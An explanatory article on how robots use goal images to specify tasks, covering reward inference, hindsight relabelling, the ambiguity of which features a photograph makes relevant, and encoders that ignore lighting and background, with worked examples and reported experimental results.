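# Goal images and the problem of inferring which features define the task

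## How a picture of the goal steers a robot

A goal image is a picture of how the world should look when a task is done. In robotics, it serves as an instruction. A person photographs a table with the mug in the right place and gives the photograph to a robot, which then acts until its camera view resembles the picture. Photographs can show details that are hard to put into words, such as the look of a neatly folded shirt, and supplying one takes no programming. But they also record the lighting, the background and every other object in view, so the robot has to infer which features define the task.

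### States, rewards and policies

Robot learning takes much of its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. The *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment. The *observation* is the part of the state that the robot's sensors pick up, typically a camera frame and the robot's joint angles. The position of a mug hidden behind a stack of plates is part of the state, even though the camera frame does not show it. A *reward* is a number that scores a state, or an action in a state, and a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy as a probability for each available action in each state. A policy's value is the expected sum of the rewards it brings, with later rewards counting for less, and the aim of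 training is to find the policy with the highest value.

Somebody has to supply the reward. Rawat and Rust point out that this is easy in chess, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Nobody has a comparable formula for cleaning a table, and hand-built formulas quickly become complicated. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) mentions an earlier project that needed a cost function with five carefully weighted terms to teach a robot to stack one brick on another. A goal image can replace the formula because a program can score a state by how closely it matches the image.

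Consider a kitchen table that six variables describe, each with four possible values.

| Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Mug position | coaster 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| Mug orientation | handle towards the window, the door, the stove or the wall |
| Plate position | place mat 1, 2, 3 or 4 |
| Arm pose | folded, raised, stretched left or stretched right |
| Lamp setting | off, dim, medium or bright |
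| Curtain position | closed, one-third open, two-thirds open or fully open |

The table has 4⁶ = 4,096 states. Its owner wants the mug on coaster 3 and does not care about anything else. Each variable is a *feature*, a measurable property of the state, and all of them except mug position are *nuisance features*, which do not affect success at the task. The *goal set* contains all the states that count as success. Here it contains the 4⁵ = 1,024 states with the mug on coaster 3, and a photograph shows one of them.

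Andrychowicz and colleagues write a goal as a function that returns 1 for states that satisfy it and 0 for the rest. The function can require one exact state, or it can test only one property, such as a horizontal coordinate. Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues (2023) apply the broader kind of goal to images in *RoboCat*, an early multi-robot system from Google DeepMind. They define the task of putting an apple in a bowl as the set of all states with the apple in the bowl, and they treat the goal image as one example of success that the robot does not have to reproduce.

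### From picture to movement

The crudest way to use a goal image is to subtract it from the camera frame pixel by pixel and prefer actions that shrink the difference. *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) describes how this fails. Large things in the picture, chiefly the robot's arm and the shadows, dominate the total difference, so the planner moves the arm to its position in the goal image instead of moving the small object. The same problem would arise at the kitchen table, where switching the lamp on or off changes nearly every pixel, while moving the mug changes two small patches.

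Later systems therefore put an *encoder* in between. This is a learned function that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, that is usually shorter than the list of pixel values. Large video encoders produce a grid of embeddings, one for each patch of the picture. If training goes well, scenes with similar contents get similar embeddings, and the distance between two embeddings measures progress better than the distance between two sets of pixels.

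Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, a robot model from Meta, use this distance in its plainest form. The encoder turns the goal image into an embedding *z*_g once, at the start, and turns each new camera frame into an embedding as it arrives. A second network, the world model, takes the current embedding and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts the embedding *ẑ* that the scene would have afterwards. The planner then looks for the sequence that minimises

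‖*ẑ*(actions) − *z*_g‖₁,

where the bars mean: subtract the lists entry by entry, drop the minus signs and add up. Suppose an encoder reduced each picture to three numbers and the goal image came out as (0.9, 0.2, 0.5). A plan with the predicted outcome (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) scores 0.2, and a plan with the predicted outcome (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) scores 0.6, so the planner prefers the plan that scores 0.2.

The planner can't try every sequence of actions, so it draws a batch of random sequences, keeps those with the lowest scores, draws a new batch from around them, and repeats this several times. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the predecessor of RoboJEPA, the robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then takes a new picture and plans again, which lets it correct for errors in its predictions. The paper's world model learned from less than 62 hours of robot video without labels for task or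 success.

On a real arm with one goal image per task, the largest RoboJEPA model, with 8 billion parameters, grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted one in 50% and completed a pick-and-place task in 27%. Larger RoboJEPA models generally did better. Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a model that takes typed instructions, which succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place trials and 0% of lifting trials. They suspect that the word "lift" is too rare in its training data, a problem that a picture avoids, but they caution that the two kinds of model were trained differently and are not directly comparable. The researchers made the goal images by running a preset robot motion and placing the object by hand. The images therefore show the arm in its final pose as well as the object, so matching the arm's pose also lowers the distance.

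Plain distance may not be a very good way to compare embeddings. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) replaces it with a learned score called an energy. In 20 trials on each of five tasks with a small real robot arm, planning with the energy from a goal image succeeded in 85 of 100 trials, compared with 60 for planning with embedding distance. When given a typed instruction instead of an image, planning with the energy succeeded in 94.

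The distance can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, with the robot receiving more reward the closer its current embedding is to the goal's. Another option is a *goal-conditioned policy*, which takes the current observation and the goal as inputs and returns an action, without computing a distance when it runs. Bousmalis and colleagues write this policy as π(*a* | *o*, *g*), the probability of action *a* given observation *o* and goal image *g*. The policy has to learn how the goal image relates to movement from training examples, each of which needs a goal.

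### Why goal images are cheap to train on

Those goals can come from the robot's own past, through a method called *hindsight relabelling*. Andrychowicz and colleagues explain it with the example of a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. The player learns little from the shot as an attempt to score, but it demonstrates how to score in a net further to the right.

A robot trying to push a mug to coaster 3 may push it to coaster 1 by mistake. The training program stores the episode with its original goal and failing reward, then stores a second copy with the goal replaced by the state in which the episode ended. Under the new goal, the same actions earn the reward for success. The swap is legitimate because the commanded goal has no effect on the dynamics (*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, 2026), so the mug would have slid the same way whatever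 the robot was trying to do.

The benefit of relabelling is clearest in a toy problem from the 2017 paper. The state is a row of *n* bits, each action flips one bit, and the only signal is whether the row matches a target. An ordinary learning algorithm solved the problem for rows of up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it solved the problem for 50 bits, where there are about 10¹⁵ states and a random search would practically never hit the target.

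A policy can learn from relabelled episodes through reinforcement learning, using the recomputed rewards, or through imitation. Imitation is simpler, but *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) notes that it uses an episode only as a success at the new goal and ignores the evidence that the actions were wrong for the old one.

Relabelling requires the program to determine which goal a given state achieves. When goals are pictures, the camera has already taken the one it needs, so any frame of a recording is a valid goal image for the actions that led up to it, and no person has to label it. This is a large part of the appeal of goal images for training on big collections of video.

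A goal image can retain details that don't matter to the task. In their robot experiments, Andrychowicz and colleagues reduced each state to the position of one object before using it as a goal, so the programmers had already chosen the relevant feature. A camera frame also includes the lamp, the curtain and the arm. Because the frame comes from the same recording as the actions that lead to it, the lighting and background are usually the same throughout, and a policy trained only on such pairs gets little practice at ignoring differences in them. Bousmalis and colleagues added a second kind of goal image for this system, the last frame of a different episode that succeeded at the same task. This required human labelling, because they found such episodes with a success detector trained on annotators' labels.

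### Goal images in recent robots

Some of the largest robot models of 2026 use this method. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a goal-conditioned policy on 14,618 hours of robot data and up to 45,938 hours of video that people had recorded from their own point of view. All the goal images came from these recordings. In 40% of the training examples, the goal was a frame from two to eight seconds ahead, in 20% the last frame of the episode, and in 20% the last frame of an upcoming step. The remaining 20% had no goal image. A learned marker distinguishes the goal image from the current view in the network's input. Ma and colleagues chose pictures because instructions in words often don't specify how objects should be arranged.

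After further training on demonstrations of desk work, their robot followed photographs of arrangements that a person had made, with the person's hands still in the picture. It filed a brown notebook in the rightmost slot of a rack when given one photograph, and in the leftmost slot when given another. With a second pair of photographs, it put the lid on a mug and then moved the mug to the monitor in one run and to the file rack in the other. The network was the same in each run, and only the goal image changed. These are single demonstrations without a success rate, but they show the policy responding to the objects in a picture despite the presence of hands that it could never reproduce. Average success was low on 20 tasks without any task-specific training, at 20.0% after training on robot data alone and 30.5% after adding all the human video.

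An image generator can also make the goal picture. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a model from the company Physical Intelligence, uses one to produce pictures of the near future while the robot works, based on the robot's current view and a short instruction. A picture of the gripper on the fridge handle shows how to grasp it, which the instruction "open the fridge door" does not specify. Ma and colleagues also used generated goal images in their simulation tests, and had a second AI model check each one. The image had to show the right object and destination, and its background and viewpoint had to match the original scene so that these nuisance features stayed constant.

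### Inferring the reward from what a person does

A picture shows where a task should end. Behaviour is another source of evidence about what a person wants, and much of the research on ambiguous goals draws on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which takes behaviour and infers a reward function that the behaviour would serve. Rawat and Rust trace the name to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. The largest application they know of inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

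People are not perfect optimisers, so the inference has to allow for mistakes. The usual assumption is that a person is *noisily rational*, which means that better options are more likely but none is impossible. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give it, the probability that a person with reward function *r* produces the trajectory ξ (a sequence of states and actions) is

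P(ξ | *r*) = exp(β·*r*(ξ)) / Σ exp(β·*r*(ξ′)),

where the sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ that the person could have produced. With β = 1 the probability is simply proportional to exp(reward). The number β expresses how reliably the person picks the best option.

Suppose the owner of the kitchen table gets a reward of 1 for putting the mug on coaster 3 and 0 for putting it anywhere else. At β = 0 the owner chooses at random and picks coaster 3 a quarter of the time. At β = 2 the probability is e² / (e² + 3), or about 71%, and at β = 5 it is 98%. A robot can use Bayes' rule to infer the owner's goal from these choices. Suppose it initially considers it equally likely that the owner wants the mug on coaster 3 and that the owner doesn't care where it stands. It then sees the owner put the mug on coaster 3. With β = 2, this choice has a probability of 71% under the first hypothesis and 25%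 under the second, so the probability that the owner wants the mug on coaster 3 rises to about 74%. If the owner does the same thing again, it rises to 89%.

Jeon and colleagues argue that the formula covers far more than demonstrations. Even the state of a room is evidence, since someone had to line up the shoes by the door. A goal image also fits if we treat it as a choice among the pictures the person could have supplied. But the robot has to guess what the alternatives were, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. For example, an open curtain in the photograph is evidence about the goal only if the owner opened it for the occasion rather than always keeping it open.

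Even with the right alternatives, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well, which Rawat and Rust call the identification problem. Some differences between these functions are harmless. For instance, adding 10 to the reward of every trajectory multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. But other differences matter a good deal. If the curtain is stuck open, a reward for having the mug on coaster 3 and a reward for having it there *with the curtain open* assign the same probability to everything the owner can do. They assign different probabilities only once somebody repairs the curtain.

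## What one goal image fixes and what it leaves out

A goal image leaves the robot with the same kind of identification problem. In the kitchen table example, the robot sees one of the 1,024 states in the owner's goal set and has to work out the other 1,023. The image fits the intended goal set no better than it fits any other set that contains the photographed state.

*Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this in its proposal for a common test for household robots. The test's designer knows the goal set *S*\*, but the robot receives only a specification *g* = φ(*s*₀, *S*\*), where *s*₀ is the starting state and φ is a process that turns a goal set into a message, such as photographing one acceptable state. The idea that a goal is a set is older. *Where do goals come from?* (2014) defines a goal as an "equivalence set of world states", in which irrelevant variables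 can take any value. Instructions in words raise the same difficulty, and *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) also treats a typed task as a hidden set of goal states.

### Counting the tasks that fit one photograph

If any collection of states can be a task, then each of the other 4,095 states of the kitchen table may or may not count as success, so 2⁴⁰⁹⁵ goal sets contain the photographed state. That number has 1,233 digits. But people rarely want arbitrary collections of states, so a robot can start from a much smaller family of tasks.

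In the simplest family, some features have to match the photograph and the rest are free. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, describe such a task with a *relevance mask* *q*, a list of ones and zeros that marks the features that count. If the photograph shows state *g*, the goal set is

G(*g*, *q*) = {*s* : *q* ⊙ *s* = *q* ⊙ *g*},

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so that every feature with a zero drops out of the comparison. If the list begins with mug position, the owner's mask is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Six features allow 2⁶ = 64 masks. The mask with six zeros would count every state as success, so nobody would need a photograph for it. The other 63 all fit the picture.

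| Features that must match | Number of masks | States in each goal set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 15 | 256 |
| 3 | 20 | 64 |
| 4 | 15 | 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |

The photographed state is the only one that satisfies all 63 masks. A robot that reproduced it exactly would succeed whatever the owner had meant, but the robot may be unable to move the curtain, and Vélez García and colleagues found that training robots to match full states greatly reduced their success at manipulation tasks. They also point out that the ambiguity is useful in hindsight relabelling. A state that the robot reaches by accident is an example of success for every goal set that contains it, so a single episode can provide training for many tasks.

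Masks cannot express relations between objects. Suppose the coasters and place mats run from left to right in matching positions, and the photograph shows the plate on mat 4. The owner may want the mug anywhere to the left of the plate. Six of the 16 combinations of mug and plate position satisfy this, which gives 6 × 256 = 1,536 states, including those with the mug on coaster 1 and the plate on mat 2. No mask produces this set. Ma and colleagues had their robot put a bottle in front of a green block in one run and on top of a purple block in another, changing only the goal image. A picture of the first arrangement fits both "in front of the green block" and "at this spot on the table", which require the same final position until somebody moves the block.

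A photograph also shows one exact position without showing how far the robot may depart from it. Batra and colleagues give the examples of a book that may lie anywhere on a table and a flower that has to go into a narrow vase. In the experiments by Andrychowicz and colleagues, the programmers set this tolerance as a fixed distance between the object and its target. A photograph also can't show either-or goals, since an owner who would accept coaster 1 or coaster 3 can photograph the mug on only one of them. Suppose that, for each feature, the owner accepts the photographed value and any subset of the other three. There are then eight possibilities per feature and 8⁶ − 1 = 262,143 goal sets, excluding the one that accepts everything. This count leaves out relations and alternatives involving two features, such as "the mug on coaster 3 or the plate on mat 4".

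Physical constraints make some of these differences harmless. Batra and colleagues observe that if a cup has to end up a few millimetres above the table top, and a saucer is the only thing to stand it on, then putting the cup at that height and putting it on the saucer are the same task. The robot does not have to choose between two descriptions of the goal if the same reachable states satisfy both.

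Philosophers face a similar problem in deciding what goal an agent has. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a mouse running through a maze towards cheese. It may want this piece or any cheese, and may want to eat it now or keep it for later. They argue that it is generally very hard to tell a goal described by *n* propositions from one described by those *n* plus one more, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The robot is better placed than someone watching the mouse because it can ask the owner or receive another picture.

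### Requiring too much

A robot can make two kinds of error when it infers the goal set. *Over-specification* means treating nuisance features as requirements, so the inferred set leaves out states the person would accept. *Under-specification* means omitting something that matters, so the inferred set includes states the person would reject. A robot can make both errors at once, for example by requiring an open curtain while ignoring the mug.

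In *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy*, Bui, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide a possible example of over-specification. They trained one policy to push blocks across a table towards the arrangement in a goal image. A second policy received two clicked points and a label for the kind of push instead of an image. A person made each test's goal image by performing the task with the robot and capturing the result. With one block on the table, the goal-image policy moved it to the right place in 60% of 20 trials. The rate fell to 40% with three blocks and 30% with five, in 10 trials each.

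Bui and colleagues suspect that the person sometimes nudged neighbouring blocks while making the goal image, and that these accidental shifts distracted the policy from the task. The figures for this task only weakly support that explanation, because the policy with clicked points also declined, from 85% to 70% and then 50%. The contrast was clearer when the robot had to bring two blocks together. The policy with clicked points stayed at 70% as other blocks were added, while the goal-image policy fell from 60% to 40%.

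The earlier paper *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) compared a robot policy that followed goal images with one that followed hand-drawn sketches, which can leave out irrelevant detail. The task was to move one object near another. When the researchers added five to nine *distractors*, objects with no part in the task, the goal-image policy retried excessively in 67% of runs, compared with 13% for the sketch policy. Without distractors, the rates were 33% and 6%. The researchers attribute the retrying to an attempt to match every detail of the image. The retrying sometimes knocked objects off the table or undid the robot's progress.

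### Leaving out what matters

The same two policies also made the opposite error. When the goal was to stand a can or bottle upright, they tended to move it to the right place without turning it. The goal image showed the correct orientation, but the policies behaved as though only position counted. A third policy, which followed typed instructions, turned the objects upright but placed them less accurately, with an average error of 7.8 pixels compared with 4.2 for the goal-image policy.

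In other cases the image lacks the information altogether. Batra and colleagues note that an object missing from the goal image could belong anywhere out of view, and that an image is a poor way to specify that one object should be inside another. If someone photographs a tidy kitchen while the scissors are in a closed drawer, a robot can reproduce the view exactly by dropping the scissors behind the bread bin instead.

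A goal image can show an object clearly without showing all of its properties. *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information and Interacts with Humans* (2026) describes a simulated household agent that carries out the instruction "Put chilled lettuce on the counter". A photograph of the result would show the lettuce on the counter but not its temperature, so a robot given only that photograph could match it by putting a warm lettuce in the same place.

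The picture may also show several things without indicating which one the person means. For example, a person might send a robot a photograph of an armchair with a potted plant beside it to show where it should go. The robot might drive to the armchair, which takes up most of the picture, when the person wanted it to check the plant.

### What a video can add

Batra and colleagues proposed a test called *rearrangement*, in which a robot must bring a room or a table into a specified state, for example by setting a table, loading a dishwasher or tidying a bedroom. The robot can receive the goal as coordinates, an image, a description in words or a list of conditions, or it can explore the room in its finished state beforehand. Because an image can underspecify the goal, they suggest a video goal, a sequence of pictures from camera positions that the designer chooses to resolve the ambiguity.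 One picture could show an open drawer with scissors inside.

This helps with hidden objects, but the robot still cannot infer which features matter. Every frame shows the same finished state, so all 63 masks still fit after a complete video tour of the kitchen table. The tour may even record more nuisance features. Another of their suggestions is for the robot to also explore rooms that are *not* in the goal state and learn from the comparison which attributes matter. More examples of success can also narrow the possibilities.

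The scoring rules for rearrangement also depend on the state in which the robot finds the room. The score is the percentage of tests on the relevant objects that the robot passes, but it drops to zero if the robot fails a "do no harm" test. In its simplest form, this test checks that every other object is still roughly where it started. Suppose the plate starts on mat 2, but the photograph shows it on mat 4. A robot that copies the whole photograph will move the plate. With the mask (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), the robot may move the plate, leave it, or even push it to mat 1 on the way to the mug. The "do no harm" test requires the robot to leave the plate on mat 2, even though the plate's position is a feature irrelevant to the task.

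### Choosing a clearer picture

Researchers in robot navigation have tried to reduce the ambiguity by controlling which pictures serve as goals. In *image-goal navigation*, a robot starts in an unfamiliar building and must find the place shown in a photograph. Early versions of the task used photographs taken at random places, with the same kind of camera as the robot's and at the same height. In *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation*, Krantz, Lee and colleagues (2022) object that such a view often shows only a wall or a stretch of hallway. Blank walls in many parts of a building can look nearly the same in a photograph, so the robot cannot identify even the photographed place, let alone the rest of the goal set.

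Krantz and colleagues replaced the random views with pictures of particular chairs, beds, toilets, couches, plants and televisions in scanned homes. A program placed virtual cameras around each object at 10-degree intervals, 0.5 to 2 metres away, and pointed them roughly at the object's centre. The program then applied two rules to each picture.

- **Object coverage:** the picture has to show more than 70% of the surface area that the cameras could see between them. This excludes views in which furniture hides most of the object.
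- **Frame coverage:** the object has to fill more than 0.02 + 0.0232 × *A* of the picture, where *A* is its observable surface area. An object with *A* = 3 needs about 9% of the picture, and one with *A* = 0.5 needs about 3%. This excludes views from too far away without ruling out small plants.

The rules were so strict that only 17 of an average of 178 candidate pictures for a chair passed, and 31% of the objects in the training buildings had no acceptable picture.

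The goal cameras also differed from the robot's. Their height varied between 0.8 and 1.5 metres and their horizontal field of view between 60 and 120 degrees, while the robot's camera sat at 1.31 metres with a field of view of 58 degrees. Krantz and colleagues wanted the pictures to resemble those a person would take, since a user should not have to crouch to the robot's height with an identical camera. The mismatch makes the task harder for systems that learned from matching cameras. In *RSRNav*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that performance drops substantially when the goal picture comes from a user's viewpoint.

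The definition of success changed too. Earlier tasks required the robot to reach the spot where the camera had stood, but here it has to stop near the object, at any of a set of positions from which the object is visible. If the picture shows a bed, stopping at a different bed is a failure. The robot's designers know these conventions in advance. A robot could not infer from the photograph alone which object the picture refers to, whether a similar object will do, or whether the camera's position matters.

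Success under these rules does not depend on the background, but the robot may still need it. One toilet looks much like another, so the robot may need the surrounding tiles and window to tell which one the picture shows. *Context-Nav* (2026) describes a later test set that adds written descriptions and separates an object's own appearance from its surroundings for this reason. A robot that discarded all nuisance features before reading the picture could lose the evidence it needs to identify the object.

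Krantz and colleagues' baseline succeeded in only 5.5% of trials in new buildings, after 3.5 billion steps of training. Deng, Yuan and Fang (2026) reached 82.6% with *AnyImageNav* on this kind of task in the same collection of buildings, although rooms that look alike can still cause false matches. They argue that a robot that has to grasp the object needs to know exactly where the camera stood, and their system estimates that position with an average error of 0.21 metres. Pictures of objects are now one type of goal among several. In a run from *HM3D-M3* (2026), a test for teams of robots, the goals were a picture of a yellow suitcase, the category "printer" and a written description of a green chair.

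Careful framing could also help at the kitchen table. Suppose coaster 3 has a recognisable pattern and the owner takes a close-up of the mug on it, leaving out the plate, arm, lamp and curtain. If the robot assumes that everything outside the frame is irrelevant, only the mug's position and orientation remain in question, and 3 masks fit instead of 63. The close-up still shows which way the handle points, so the robot may turn the mug unnecessarily. If the owner also wanted the plate on mat 4, the robot's assumption would make it ignore the plate.

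## Image encoders that ignore lighting and background

A close-up keeps the lamp and the curtain out of the picture. An encoder can ignore them in an ordinary photograph if it is *invariant* to these nuisance features, meaning that its output stays the same when they change. An encoder invariant to the lamp setting would give a goal photograph taken in bright light and a camera frame taken in dim light the same embedding, provided the rest of the scene matched. The lamp would add nothing to the distance the planner minimises.

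### Why reconstruction keeps the lighting

*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) trained one network to compress each camera image into a short embedding and a second to rebuild the image from it. The robot practised on goals it generated by sampling embeddings, with rewards based on embedding distance. But an embedding trained to rebuild pixels also encodes lighting and background, so embedding distance has the same weakness as pixel distance.

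Suppose a picture of the kitchen table has 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Turning the lamp up one setting changes every pixel by 0.1, while moving the mug changes 100 pixels by 0.6. An embedding that gets the lamp setting wrong adds 10,000 × 0.1² = 100 to the squared error of the rebuilt picture, compared with 100 × 0.6² = 36 for getting the mug's position wrong. If the embedding has room for only one, training favours encoding the lamp setting.

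*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) gives the same explanation for the weaknesses of a recent video encoder. A reconstruction loss penalises every pixel error equally, so the encoder devotes capacity to textures, lighting and backgrounds. The V-JEPA encoders instead learn by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of a video. Two pictures that differ only in brightness can have nearly the same target embedding, in which case training doesn't push the encoder to record the brightness.

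It doesn't force the encoder to drop the brightness either. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, point out that a background that stays the same from frame to frame is very easy to predict. An encoder can therefore reduce its prediction error by recording the background instead of the moving objects.

### Altered pictures and video order

The most direct remedy is *data augmentation*. The training program changes the brightness, tint or background of a goal image but keeps the correct actions, so a policy that reacts to those changes makes more errors. Hindsight relabelling rarely provides such examples. But the designer has to choose what to alter, and so has to judge which features are irrelevant to the task. Training on pictures with the mug's handle turned at random would teach a robot to ignore which way the handle points, which suits the owner in the example but not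 one who wants it to point towards the door.

Videos can be used to train an encoder without a list of alterations. R3M (2022), an encoder trained on recordings of people's everyday activities, learns to give frames close together in time more similar embeddings than frames that are far apart or from different videos. It also learns to match videos with written descriptions. Temporal order favours features that change during a task, such as the position of a mug, because a wall that never changes doesn't help the encoder tell how far apart two frames are. But comparing frames from different videos also rewards the encoder for recording background features such as wallpaper, which make it easy to tell one kitchen from another.

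VIP (2022) uses video to estimate how much of a task remains. It starts from a reinforcement learning problem in which every step before the goal costs 1. If later rewards count in full, the value of a frame is then minus the number of steps left. VIP expresses this value as a negative distance between embeddings,

V(*o*, *g*) = −‖φ(*o*) − φ(*g*)‖,

where φ is the encoder, *o* the current image and *g* the goal image. Suppose the mug is eight steps from coaster 3. The encoder should place the current picture at a distance of 8 from the goal image, and a good step should reduce the distance to 7. The value rises from −8 to −7, and the robot can use this increase of 1 as its reward for the step. Training requires no action labels, because frames from the same video serve as the current image and the goal.

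A lamp that stays on throughout a video contributes nothing to the distance between its frames, so VIP's training does little to remove it from the embedding. Lighting can then affect the distance when the owner's photograph is lit differently from the room. If fading daylight regularly accompanies a task in the training videos, the encoder can also learn to treat it as progress. The distance is the same in both directions, although many tasks are not. For example, a person can break an egg but can't restore it.

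### Comparing futures instead of pictures

*Goal-Aware Prediction* (2020) gives a world model the current picture and the goal, and trains it to predict the difference that will remain between the scene and the goal instead of the whole future scene. If a patch of wall has brightness 0.8 in both pictures, the difference is 0 and the model doesn't need to represent the wall's brightness. A mug on the wrong coaster leaves differences at both its current and intended positions. In training, the goal comes from the same episode, so a constant background cancels out. In use, a goal photograph taken under a brighter lamp differs from the scene almost everywhere. A plate on the wrong mat also leaves a difference, and subtraction cannot show that the owner doesn't care where the plate is.

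*Bisimulation* treats two states as equivalent if they bring the same reward now and lead to states that are equivalent in turn. *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the idea to pairs consisting of a state and a goal. When each action has one certain outcome, the distance between two such pairs *x* and *y* is

*d*(*x*, *y*) = |*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)| + γ·*d*(*x*⁺, *y*⁺),

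where *r* is the reward, *x*⁺ and *y*⁺ are the pairs one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later differences. Consider two states with the mug on coaster 2, one with the lamp on and one with it off. If the reward depends only on the mug and the robot pushes it to coaster 3 in both, the rewards match at every step. The distance is 0, and the encoder learns to merge the two states. If the mug in one of them is already on coaster 3, that state brings a reward of 1 now and the other brings 0. The rewards match after the push, so the distance is 1.

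The encoder can merge the two lamp settings only because the reward doesn't depend on the lamp. If the reward instead required an exact match with a photograph in which the lamp is on, the two states would lead to different rewards, and the encoder would have to distinguish them. Somebody therefore has to decide which features count before bisimulation can discard the rest.

### A test with new backgrounds and moving dots

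Toso and colleagues removed the reward from this formula so that an encoder could learn from recordings without rewards. Their encoder takes the embedding of each image patch from DINOv2, a general image encoder, and shortens it from 384 numbers to 32. Training pushes the distance between two embeddings towards γ times the distance that a world model predicts one step later.

This rule has a trivial solution in which every state gets the same embedding and all distances are 0. If the predictions are accurate and γ is below 1, this is the only exact solution, because the largest distance *D* must satisfy *D* ≤ γ*D*, which is true only when *D* = 0. Toso and colleagues therefore added a term that keeps the embeddings spread out. They applied it unequally across directions, because the direction in which DINOv2's embeddings vary most mainly reflects the background. The term therefore depends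 on the designers' judgement about what counts as background.

One experiment compared three models in PointMaze, a simulated task in which an agent must reach the position shown in a goal image. The first was DINO-WM, a world model that plans directly with DINOv2 embeddings. The second was DINO-WM with data augmentation, in which 40% of the training data had new background colours or gradients. The third was JEPA-Bisim. Each model planned five steps ahead.

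The researchers tested every model on 50 pairs of starting and goal positions, with the original background and under five changes that affected only the maze's appearance. In the last of these, coloured dots moved through the maze without touching the agent. The table converts the reported percentages into successes out of 50.

| Condition | DINO-WM | DINO-WM with augmentation | JEPA-Bisim |
|---|---|---|---|
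| Original background | 40 | 41 | 39 |
| Slight change | 36 | 41 | 40 |
| Colour gradient | 30 | 41 | 38 |
| Large colour change | 28 | 34 | 43 |
| Large colour gradient | 24 | 32 | 39 |
| Moving dots | 39 | 41 | 41 |

The dots made almost no difference, but new backgrounds reduced DINO-WM's successes by up to 16. Augmentation fully prevented this drop for the two milder background changes and partly prevented it for the larger ones. Toso and colleagues note that the randomised training pictures did not cover the large gradient. JEPA-Bisim stayed close to its original score throughout. With the large gradient, its lead of 15 successes over plain DINO-WM is too big to be due to chance, but its lead of 7 over the augmented version could be partly due to chance.

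The second task was PushT, in which the robot pushes a block into the pose shown in a goal image. The researchers trained DINO-WM and JEPA-Bisim on only 1,000 samples. With the original background, DINO-WM succeeded in 48% of trials and JEPA-Bisim in 36%. Averaged over the five changes, DINO-WM's success rate fell to about 25%, and JEPA-Bisim's only to about 33%. The moving dots were now among the most damaging changes for DINO-WM, cutting its successes from 24 to 6.

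JEPA-Bisim also relied on its general image encoder. With an encoder trained from scratch instead, it succeeded in 34 of 50 PointMaze trials with the original background and 13 with the large colour change.

### Actions and discrete codes

An *inverse-dynamics encoder* learns from the robot's actions. A network receives the embeddings of two successive frames and predicts the action the robot took between them. The lamp setting doesn't help with this prediction, so the encoder can leave it out. However, the arm's movement may reveal the action so clearly that the encoder can leave out the mug as well. Some versions therefore use frames further apart, and others combine action prediction with other objectives. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) adds an inverse-dynamics network to a world model that plans towards goal images. It also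 adds a second network that ties the embeddings to measured physical quantities.

Another approach is to make the embedding coarser. In *Discrete Factorial Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned RL*, Islam, Zang and colleagues (2022) cut each embedding into segments and replace each segment with the nearest entry from a learned list of codes. They tried between 1 and 16 segments, and 16 worked best. The reward is the share of codes that match between the current image and the goal image, so a robot that matches 12 of 16 receives 0.75. A slight flicker of the lamp usually doesn't change which code is nearest to each segment, so the reward stays the same.

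Islam and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the return a robot can expect for goals it has not seen in training. The bound is the average return on the training goals minus a margin that shrinks as the number of those goals grows. Without discrete codes, a further amount is subtracted because the robot fits the exact training goals more closely than others near them. This amount also disappears as the number of training goals grows. But the average return on the training goals is measured with the codes in place, so a list of codes too coarse to distinguish two coasters would also lower the bound.

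The codes discard small differences, whether or not those differences matter to the task. A slight turn of the mug may change none of the codes even when it is important, and a large change in lighting can still change several. In the simpler environments, Islam and colleagues trained the underlying encoder by reconstruction, which favours nuisance features that cover many pixels.

### World models that plan towards goal images

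V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot world model in *V-JEPA 2*, combines an encoder trained on more than a million hours of video with a predictor trained on robot recordings. The paper tests it on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in those recordings, with 10 trials per task in each. The arms reached the position in the goal image in every reaching trial. They grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and completed pick-and-place tasks in 80% of trials with the cup and 65% with the box. Octo, a goal-conditioned policy fine-tuned with hindsight relabelling, also reached every position but completed only 15% of pick-and-place trials with the cup and 10% with the box.

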